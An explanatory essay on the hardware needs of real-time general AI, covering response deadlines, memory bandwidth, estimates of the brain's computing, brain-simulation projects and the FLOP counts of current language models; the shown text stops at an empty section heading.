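# Computing requirements of real-time general AI: speed, energy and hardware faults

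## What running a general AI in real time means

A general AI is a machine that can do most of what a person can do, including following speech and images, reasoning, remembering, planning and acting, in situations its makers did not individually prepare it for. It may be a single system or several parts joined tightly enough to work as one. It runs in real time if its responses arrive in time to be useful. Generality tends to require large models, which take longer to answer, so generality and speed compete for the same hardware.

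General AI has no settled definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it on ten equally weighted abilities. One of these is speed, which includes reaction time and the pace of reading and writing. In the paper's tests, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but three out of ten for speed. It was quick with text and slow with pictures and sound. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but its result shows that an AI can be very capable and still too slow.

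Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also treats physical ability as adding to generality but not necessary for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to such definitions, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because an intelligence that doesn't need to be able to walk is not very general. The objection has some force for a question about hardware, since movement sets the tightest deadlines, so movement counts here as part of what a person can do.

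The subject here is running a model, which means using its existing weights to compute an output from new input. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Training sets them, and developers do most of it beforehand, on large clusters of machines, with no deadline set by events in the outside world.

Training a model and running it affect each other. Extra training can reduce the computing a model needs in use. In *RAPID*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent about an hour per task training small models to take over from a large robot-control model, which cut the computing needed in use by 98.68%. A general AI that learns on the job would also have to do some training while it runs. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories, and suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the weights with experience might fix this.

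### The deadlines

A system runs in real time if it reliably delivers its results by a deadline, whether that deadline is short or long. A chess program that has an hour on its clock and always moves within the hour runs in real time, but flight controls that usually react in a hundredth of a second and occasionally take a whole second do not. Engineers call a system hard real time if a late result counts as a failure, as in flight controls, and soft real time if a late result only loses some of its value, as in a booking system. A general AI would face both kinds of deadline in the course of a day.

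A common measure is the real-time factor, which is computing time divided by the length of the events that the machine is simulating or acting in. At 1 or less, the machine keeps up on average, but that is not enough, because individual results can still come late. For example, a program that transcribes ten seconds of speech in five seconds has a factor of 0.5, but if it cannot start until the speaker has finished, its transcript arrives five seconds late.

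A real-time AI faces its shortest deadlines when it controls a body. In the humanoid robot that Song and colleagues used, one controller sets target angles for all the joints 50 times a second, and a much simpler, lower-level controller turns those targets into joint torques 1,000 times a second. The first has 20 milliseconds (ms) for each computation, and the second has 1 ms. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar pair of controllers that run 50 and 500 times a second.

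The human body divides the work similarly. *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* (Kurtzer, 2015) reports that the spinal cord alone produces the first correction to a sudden push on the arm, 20 to 45 ms after the push. A second reflex, which involves the brain and accounts for the mechanics of the whole arm, follows at about 50 to 100 ms. Voluntary reactions take more than 100 ms. The definition includes "several parts joined tightly" because the part that reasons need not run a thousand times a second if a simpler part does.

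In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) timed the deliberate responses of 1,469 adults, who pressed a button as soon as a target appeared on a screen. The mean was 231 ms. The monitor and mouse accounted for about 18 ms of that, leaving 213 ms for the person. In other laboratories, such equipment can add as much as 100 ms. A machine's deadline likewise covers the camera, the network connection and the motor as well as the computing in between.

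Levinson and Torreira (2015) report in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* that the gap between speakers in conversation averages about 200 ms, although preparing even a single word takes 600 ms or more. They calculate that people cannot simply be waiting for silence before they reply. A listener needs about 200 ms to tell a real silence from the pause inside a consonant such as *p* or *t*, and choosing between two replies that are already prepared takes another 350 ms. Replies would then begin after about 550 ms, but 70 to 82% begin within 500 ms. So listeners must be predicting the end of the other person's turn and preparing their answer before that turn ends.

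The exact figure depends on the language and the sample. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a comparison of ten languages that found a mean gap of 208 ms before answers to yes-or-no questions, with means of 7 ms for Japanese speakers and 469 ms for Danish speakers. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a newer study of 24 languages found an average gap of 59 ms. The upper limit may be more useful to a designer. Levinson and Torreira cite experiments in which a gap of 600 ms or longer led listeners to expect an unwelcome answer, so a machine that pauses that long may sound reluctant.

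Timing requirements are looser for text. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. The average for reading aloud is 183. A machine that writes about four words a second therefore keeps up with the average reader.

Some work can wait for minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in each turn before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran past 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. These figures show how long users tolerated waiting, which is not quite a deadline. Users did sometimes lose patience, and in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% came because Claude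 was "slow, hanging, or excessive".

| Activity | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Setting joint torques in a humanoid robot | 1 to 2 ms | Song and colleagues; *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* |
| Setting joint targets in the same robots | 20 ms | the same |
| Correcting a pushed arm by reflex (human) | 20 to 100 ms | Kurtzer |
| Pressing a button at a visual signal (human) | 213 ms | Woods and colleagues |
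| Replying in conversation | about 200 ms; awkward from about 600 ms | Levinson and Torreira |
| Writing at the pace of a silent reader | 250 ms per word | Brysbaert |
| Speaking at the pace of reading aloud | 330 ms per word | Brysbaert |
| Finishing one turn of a coding task | 45 seconds (median) to 45 minutes | Anthropic |

The table spans a factor of more than a million from top to bottom. The rows marked "human" show what people achieve, and they are requirements for a machine only where it has to match a person.

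### What the machine computes

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which turn one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. To compute each output of a layer, the computer multiplies the layer's inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. One trip from the first layer to the last is called a pass.

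A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Software splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. Each pass through the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass. This stage is called decoding. In its basic form, a 300-token answer takes 300 passes, one after another. Processing the question is much faster because all its tokens are available from the start, so one pass can handle many of them in parallel.

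Pictures, sound and movement go through the same kind of arithmetic. The small network in Song and colleagues' robot takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs a short series of movement commands in a single pass.

### One machine, several requirements

The DGX Spark is a desktop computer for AI, 15 centimetres square, made by the chip company NVIDIA. It is a convenient test case because it has a single main chip. Suppose that it has to run Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, and that each weight takes up one byte.

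The Spark has enough memory to hold the model, whose weights take up 70 of its 128 gigabytes (GB). The H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator (a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks), has 80 GB, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need thirteen H100s just to hold it.

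Arithmetic rate is the number of operations a computer performs per second. One operation on two numbers is a FLOP, so the rate is measured in FLOP/s. NVIDIA lists the Spark at up to 10^15 FLOP/s, a theoretical peak that assumes four-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. Real workloads reach some fraction of the peak, called the utilisation. Llama uses all its weights for every token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, so each token takes about 140 billion FLOP. (Some models use only a share of their weights for each token, called the active parameters.) At the advertised rate, the Spark would process about 7,000 tokens a second.

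LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, measured the Spark reading input at 803 tokens a second and writing output at 2.7 tokens a second.

The gap comes from memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can fetch from memory, which is 273 GB per second on the Spark. The 70 GB of weights don't fit on the chip, so it has to fetch them all again for every pass, which takes 70 ÷ 273 = 0.26 seconds. Each fetch serves many tokens when the chip is reading a prompt but only one when it is writing, so the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of the writing time. At one token per pass, the Spark can write at most 3.9 tokens a second, or 234 a minute, however good the software is. Even if every token were a whole word, that would be slightly slower than Brysbaert's average reader. The measured rate, 162 tokens a minute, is too slow even for reading aloud.

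More arithmetic speed would not help here, and a machine with less of it can run the model faster. The programmer Simon Willison cites a comparison that puts the Spark at 100 trillion FLOP/s, a tenth of NVIDIA's four-bit peak, and Apple's M3 Ultra chip at 26 trillion. But the Apple chip has three times the bandwidth, 819 GB per second, and the same division gives it a ceiling of 11.7 tokens a second for this model. Data-centre accelerators have still more bandwidth, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the chip.

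Latency is the time between an input and the response to it. If a 1,000-token question arrives all at once, the Spark takes about 1.2 seconds to read it, six times the usual gap between turns in a conversation. A 300-token answer then takes nearly two minutes. vLLM (2026), another project that makes software for running models, advises showing each token as it appears, so that the user can start reading before the answer is finished. The full answer still takes just as long, so this doesn't help a program that needs all of it before acting.

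Throughput is the total work done per second for all users together, and it is easy to mistake for speed. If eight people query the Spark at the same time, one fetch of the weights can serve all eight, and total output rises severalfold, but each person still waits at least as long as they would alone. A data centre can therefore produce millions of tokens a second and still miss every deadline in the upper half of the table.

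Power and reliability are also separate requirements. The Spark comes with a 240-watt power supply, and its main chip accounts for up to 140 watts. That is easy to supply at a desk, but a walking robot would have to carry the batteries. Reliability means that the machine keeps running and computes correctly, and none of the figures above measures either.

### The brain

Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. The human brain is therefore the only hardware known to be capable of it, and it meets all the human deadlines in the table.

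A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals from other cells and sends out a spike when those signals add up to enough. A spike is a pulse of voltage that lasts about a millisecond. A synapse is the junction where a spike from one neuron makes the next one more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect changes with learning, so a synapse is the closest thing in the brain to a weight.

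The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that, with so small a sample, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for sizing a computer, because other uncertainties are far larger.

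One of those is the number of synapses, generally given as 10^14 to 10^15. The usual estimate, described in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each and halves the result, because each synapse connects two neurons. With 86 billion neurons, the range corresponds to 2,300 to 23,000 synapses per neuron.

The brain does all this on roughly 20 watts (Katti and colleagues give 17 to 20), a twelfth of what the Spark's power supply can deliver. By their breakdown, the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts. Communication between neurons takes 1.67 watts and computation only about 0.05, so in the brain too, moving signals takes far more energy than computing with them. The remaining watt or so is used to change the synapses, which is learning, so the brain's 20 watts cover training as well as running.

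## How much computing the human brain suggests is enough

People can estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work, but nobody can measure the brain's own speed in FLOP/s because it does not work in FLOP. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked what rate of arithmetic would be enough for any mental task the brain can perform. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. They disagreed, and the estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

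### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Simulating every molecule would take an enormous amount of computing, but most of that detail may not matter. A process inside a neuron affects what a person does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can skip or summarise the rest.

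Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the calculation:

1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and an average neuron probably spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals of a spike at a synapse every second.
2. Each arrival costs 1 to 100 FLOP. One FLOP covers the simplest model, in which the spike adds a fixed weight to the receiving neuron's total. The rest is an allowance for complications. The synapses therefore need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
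3. Each neuron also has to "decide" when to fire, which costs 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s. For roughly 10^11 neurons, that is another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
4. Learning, and signals other than spikes, fit within the same range.

The numbers are so rough that adding steps 2 and 3 makes no difference, and the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The estimate depends as much on the firing rate as on the number of synapses, and many earlier estimates assumed a higher rate. At 10 spikes a second, the synapses alone would need 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

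Step 3 is fairly generous. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the computing needed for common neuron models. The simplest of these, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires and resets when the charge reaches a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. It takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond, so the top of Carlsmith's range is enough to run one for each neuron. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

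Step 4 is harder to defend. For learning, the argument is that several existing models of how synapses change would fit the budget, and that a computer could update the slower changes less often. The other signals include chemicals that spread through the tissue, electric fields, and signals from brain cells that are not neurons. Carlsmith's best guess is that these would not add much to the total, because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, or have a less clear role, though they may well be important to thinking. Not all of the experts agreed.

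### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's second approach, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly. It measures how much computing the computer needs for that job and scales that amount up to the whole brain.

The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, processes what the eye sees and sends the result to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, which would take about 10^9 calculations a second. It can also do other things, such as anticipate motion and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks predict the retina's output spikes for natural images better than other models do, but they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 10^3 to 10^6,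 depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

For the visual cortex, which handles sight, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that pace the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

The estimate then needs two guesses. The first is that matching a person would take perhaps 100 times more computing, or 10^12 FLOP/s, because such networks make mistakes that people do not. The second is that perhaps 1% of the visual cortex is classifying images, since it also does much else. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so this 1% is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain, by 1,000 to 10,000 times, gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls both guesses "very made-up" and also works out a low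 and a high version.

| Starting point | Computing for that part | Multiplied by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, edges and motion only | 10^9 calculations/s | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^12 to 10^15 calculations/s |
| Retina, networks that predict its spikes | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Visual cortex, low guesses | 10^11 FLOP/s | 100 to 1,000 | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
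| Visual cortex, middle guesses | 10^12 FLOP/s | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Visual cortex, high guesses | 10^13 FLOP/s | 3,000 to 30,000 | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s |

Results that differ by a factor of 10^8 cannot confirm the mechanistic estimate, but the visual cortex offers weak evidence that it is not far too low. Scaling up from the visual cortex gives a figure well above 10^17 FLOP/s only if we assume that a model of just 1% of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process sight, would need a thousand times as much computing as the picture-sorting network. The retina networks imply a higher figure, but nobody has shown that they need to be so large.

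AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* instead bases its estimate on communication, comparing how many connections signals cross per second in the brain and in eight supercomputers. If the brain had the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as the supercomputers, it would perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. But the brain's design is so different that there is little reason to expect the same ratio.

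Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%, partly because of an argument from the brain's energy budget. These probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgments after a long investigation. Carlsmith did not try to consult a representative group of experts, and thinks the selection may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

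### Enough, necessary and equivalent

Carlsmith compares the figure to the number of bricks in a bridge. Suppose that someone wants to bridge a river with bricks, and the only existing bridge took 100,000. That many bricks is enough, but a cleverer design might use half as many. Similarly, the brain is one working example of general intelligence, so its computing is enough but may be more than necessary. The brain evolved under constraints that engineers do not face. For instance, it had to grow from a single cell and could never be redesigned from scratch.

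"The brain's FLOP/s" is ambiguous, although people often quote a figure for it. Similarly, the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge could mean the number with the same weight, the same strength or the same cost. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper about the computing that civilisations could build, counts hardware in brains of 10^16 FLOP/s each. It treats this as a convenient unit, good to within a factor of ten, and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind.

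This much computing is enough only with the right software, which may be very hard to create, and with enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy. The DGX Spark already has an advertised peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, but its memory and bandwidth cannot keep its arithmetic units busy when it writes text with a large model.

### The case for 10^14

A lower estimate, about 10^14 FLOP/s, comes from the same formula with lower inputs. The large neurons of the cortex have thousands of synapses, but many neurons elsewhere have far fewer, so 10^14 synapses may be a better guess than 10^15. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, these synapses receive 10^13 to 10^14 spikes a second in total. One FLOP per spike received may be enough, because in some models a neuron combines its inputs with little more than yes-or-no logic.

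Simulating a machine's parts can take far more computing than doing the machine's job. A computer can multiply two numbers in one operation, but if it simulates a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, the same multiplication takes many thousands. Carlsmith gives this as one reason the mechanistic range could be too high, since the same method can overstate what human-made computers do. If engineers understood how the brain learns and reasons, they could write those procedures directly for a chip and simulate no neurons at all. That might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100 or more, but nobody can check the number until somebody knows the procedures.

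If 10^14 FLOP/s were really all it took, the arithmetic would fit on about one gaming graphics card. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 reaches 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s.

The main objection is that the card reaches this rate only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning most possible connections between neurons do not exist. If the card fills the gaps with zeros to use its fast circuits, the 10^14 synapses become at least 10^15 table entries, and going through them 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

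If the card instead stores only the synapses that exist, it has the same problem as the Spark, because it must fetch about one byte from memory for each operation. That comes to 10^14 bytes a second, and each card can fetch only 10^12, so the job needs 100 cards for bandwidth alone. Storing the weights takes more than 4,000 cards, because at one byte per synapse they take up 100 terabytes and each card holds 24 gigabytes.

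But a machine may not need a weight for every synapse. Language models hold a great deal of knowledge in a few hundred gigabytes or less, and by that comparison an adult's knowledge might fit into 10 to 100 GB. One card has enough bandwidth to read all of it 10 to 100 times a second, though 100 GB is more than one card can hold.

Much of the disagreement is about why the brain has so many synapses. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, so the brain may need a separate copy of the same information everywhere it is used, while a chip does not. But having so many adjustable connections may also let people learn a lot from little experience, in which case a machine with far fewer would lose some of that ability. Neuroscience has not settled this, so I would not rely on the 10^14 figure to decide how much memory to buy.

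### The case for more

Detailed models of single neurons give higher estimates. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues used a deep neural network to predict how one neuron responds to its inputs. A brain's worth of such networks could need about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 for each neuron, which is 10,000 times the most that step 3 allows. As with the retina networks, the size of a network that imitates a neuron gives only an upper limit on the computing needed, and a different kind of model might need much less.

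The higher figures mostly come from the 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It estimates the computing needed to simulate the brain at different levels of detail, and AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants in the roadmap's workshop thought most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s. Adding the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, including its ion channels, raises this to 10^22, and adding the chemistry inside the cells raises it to 10^25. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the roadmap's figures for all levels range from 10^15 to 10^30.

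Emulating a brain is a stricter goal than building a general AI. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of detail. Preserving a particular person's memories might require simulating the brain's chemistry. If a machine only has to plan a journey or hold a conversation as well as a person can, it does not have to arrive at its answers in the same way. The roadmap's larger numbers therefore do not contradict Carlsmith's, unless reproducing the brain's abilities turns out to require simulating its chemistry.

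### The memory of an emulated brain

Emulation estimates are still useful because they include memory. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, estimates that emulating a mouse brain takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5×10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so each neuron takes an average of 14 to 29 kilobytes and 70 to 140 million FLOP/s. Multiplying by the 86 billion neurons of a human brain gives 1.2 to 2.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and about 6×10^18 to 1.2×10^19 FLOP/s. The website's own figures for a human brain are similar, at 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10^19 FLOP/s.

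That is 10,000 times Carlsmith's 10^15, even though the neurons in these estimates are not especially detailed. Much of the difference comes from how often the computer updates each synapse. The usual simulation recalculates every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that is 10^18 to 10^19 updates a second. Carlsmith counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once every one to ten seconds.

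Simulations can also be event-driven, updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude, though by less if the neurons fire often, because tracking the events also takes computation. Chips that communicate by spikes use the same principle. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives 1 million to 10 million operations a second for a simple neuron, or about 10^17 to 10^18 a second for a human brain. Estimates from groups that share authors therefore differ by a factor of ten or more.

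The memory requirement does not shrink in this way, because the computer has to store every synapse whether or not a spike reaches it. Storing 1.2 to 2.5 petabytes would take about 4,300 to 8,500 accelerators with 288 GB of memory each, or 15,000 to 31,000 H100s.

A human neuron may need more memory than a mouse neuron because it may have more synapses. The website gives the mouse brain a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres and about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which works out to roughly 3,000 synapses per neuron. Dividing synapses by neurons for the human brain gives 1,200 to 11,600, counting each synapse once. If memory grows in proportion to synapses, the upper figure would raise the requirement to between 4.5 and 9 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 16,000 to 32,000 of the larger accelerators.

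Machines of this size exist. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the Colossus cluster of the AI company xAI, whose first 100,000 H100 GPUs have a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s and 8 petabytes of memory (80 GB each). But they assume in their estimates that the connections between chips are fast enough, and they warn that this may not be true. Schons expects that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data.

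### Simulations with as many neurons as a brain

Two teams have run simulations with 86 billion neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes the first, the Digital Brain, which used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs.

The Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 times slower at 15 a second and 118.8 times slower at 30. These firing rates are well above the 0.1 to 1 a second that Carlsmith considers likely, but lower rates would probably not have helped much. A straight line through the first two results suggests that even with its neurons nearly silent, the simulation would run more than 50 times slower than real time.

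Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, roughly doubled the number of synapses, to 100 trillion. Their simulation ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers in a cluster) of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. It sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s (2.4×10^16 FLOP/s), about 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not say how much brain activity it covered, so there is no published real-time factor.

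Utilisation is low partly because, when a spike arrives, the computer fetches a synapse from a scattered place in memory and does only a little arithmetic with it. The messages between processors are also small, averaging 357 bytes, while the network needs messages of several kilobytes to approach full speed. At 1.1% utilisation, a machine would need a peak of about 10^17 FLOP/s to deliver Carlsmith's 10^15. A general AI built from ordinary neural networks would not have to work this way, so the extra requirement may apply only to brain simulation.

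CerebroSim's full model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. This is within the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated.

Both teams estimated the connections between small brain regions from scans and then chose the individual synapses at random, so neither simulation copies a real person's wiring. Schons notes that the scan behind the Digital Brain was a million times coarser than the width of a cell. The Digital Brain also had only about 560 synapses per neuron and, unlike CerebroSim, left out the delay before a spike reaches its target.

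Lu and colleagues used the Digital Brain to simulate one mental task, in a limited sense. A team member looked at pictures in a brain scanner and rated how pleasant they were. The simulation never received the pictures. Lu and colleagues inferred from the scans what signals had entered the person's visual area, then fed those signals into the model, where they spread. A separate statistical model, fitted to the person's real brain activity, turned the simulated activity into ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones (1 would be a perfect match). The result is some evidence that activity spread through the model along realistic routes, but it does not show that the model could see or judge anything. CerebroSim reproduced a brain at rest, with and without epilepsy, and performed no task.

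Neither model can learn, because its synapses never change during a run. CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating a synapse from a random-number formula whenever a spike needs it, instead of storing it. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Regeneration works only because the synapses are random and fixed. A simulated brain that had learned a language would have to store the synapses that learning had changed.

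## How much computing today's AI models use to think

Anyone can count the operations in a language model whose design is public, so its computing needs are much less uncertain than the brain's. The count is the sum of the arithmetic on the model's weights and the arithmetic for attention, the step that brings in information from the text so far.

### Two operations per weight

Language models generally perform about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, as in the count for Llama on the DGX Spark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) helped make this rule standard.

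The rule counts only active parameters because most large models are now mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2.6*, an open-weight model released in 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. Each of its expert layers has 384 experts and uses eight of them, plus one that is always on, so only 32 billion parameters are active for any token.

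This design saves arithmetic but needs more memory. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier model of the same shape, describes tests in which models got better as their total number of weights grew, even though the number of active weights stayed fixed. To reach the same error, a model that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much training arithmetic as one that used one in 48.

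A few recent models use the same weights more than once per token, so they need more than the usual 2 or so FLOP per active weight. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists one, Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle 12 layers three times. It has 3.4 billion distinct active weights but uses weights 5.4 billion times per token, so each token takes about 10.8 billion FLOP instead of 6.8 billion.

### Attention and context memory

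The context is all the text the model can draw on, including what it has already written. For every token in the context, each layer stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers. To process a new token, the layer compares it with every stored key and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Each layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values.

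Every number in every key and value takes one multiplication and one addition. The formula in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI trends, is therefore:

FLOP for attention = 2 × (numbers per key + numbers per value) × tokens in context × heads × layers

Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, and each key and each value contains about 128 numbers, so attention takes about 2 million FLOP per token in the context to process input. When generating output, the model works directly on a compressed copy of the keys and values, which reduces the data it has to fetch but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, to 8 million FLOP.

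At 8,000 tokens of context, Kimi's attention takes as much computing as its weights do. Older designs reach this point at much longer contexts. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts it at about 64,000 tokens for a large model that uses all its weights. Kimi reaches it sooner partly because so few of its weights are active.

The stored keys and values, called the KV cache, also take up memory. The textbook's example, a medium-sized model with full-size keys and values, needs about a megabyte per token. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes per token at one byte per number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that needs only 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. The model shares one set of keys and values among several layers and stores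 them as four-bit numbers. Because it also attends only to a selection of the earlier tokens, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context increases the arithmetic per token by only a quarter.

### A worked example

Kimi K2.6's size is public and Epoch AI has studied the model in detail, though it is no longer the largest open-weight model. Its 32 billion active weights require 64 billion FLOP per token. The table adds the computation for attention and gives the rate of arithmetic needed to write 100 tokens a second, about 20 times as fast as people read.

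| Tokens in context | FLOP per written token | FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second | Context memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6.4×10^10 | 6.4×10^12 | Almost none |
| 8,000 | 1.3×10^11 | 1.3×10^13 | 0.28 GB |
| 128,000 | 1.1×10^12 | 1.1×10^14 | 4.5 GB |
| 262,000 (the maximum) | 2.2×10^12 | 2.2×10^14 | 9.2 GB |

At four bits each, the weights take up 500 GB, so holding them requires two accelerators with 288 GB of memory each, or seven H100s. A single gaming card has a peak speed well above what the arithmetic in the first two rows requires, but it doesn't have enough memory.

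Larger models need more computing and more memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active. That comes to 208 billion FLOP per token, not counting attention, or 2.1×10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The makers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, but Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6.

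### Why this is hard to compare with the brain

Carlsmith considers 10^15 FLOP/s probably enough to match the brain. Kimi K2.6 needs less than a hundredth of that with little context, and about a ninth with 128,000 tokens of context. These fractions do not measure how efficiently the brain computes or how close Kimi comes to being a mind.

Carlsmith's figure covers seeing, hearing, moving and learning, all at once and at the brain's speed. Kimi's figure is an exact count for one program producing one stream of text, at a speed chosen for the example. At ten tokens a second, Kimi's figure would be ten times lower, and the model would be slower but just as capable.

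Tokens also don't correspond to human thoughts at any fixed rate. A model may need thousands of tokens for something that a person sees at a glance, or it may write in a minute a program that would take a person an afternoon. It would be better to compare the total computing each uses to do the same task equally well, though the model's total depends heavily on how it is used.

### What multiplies the cost

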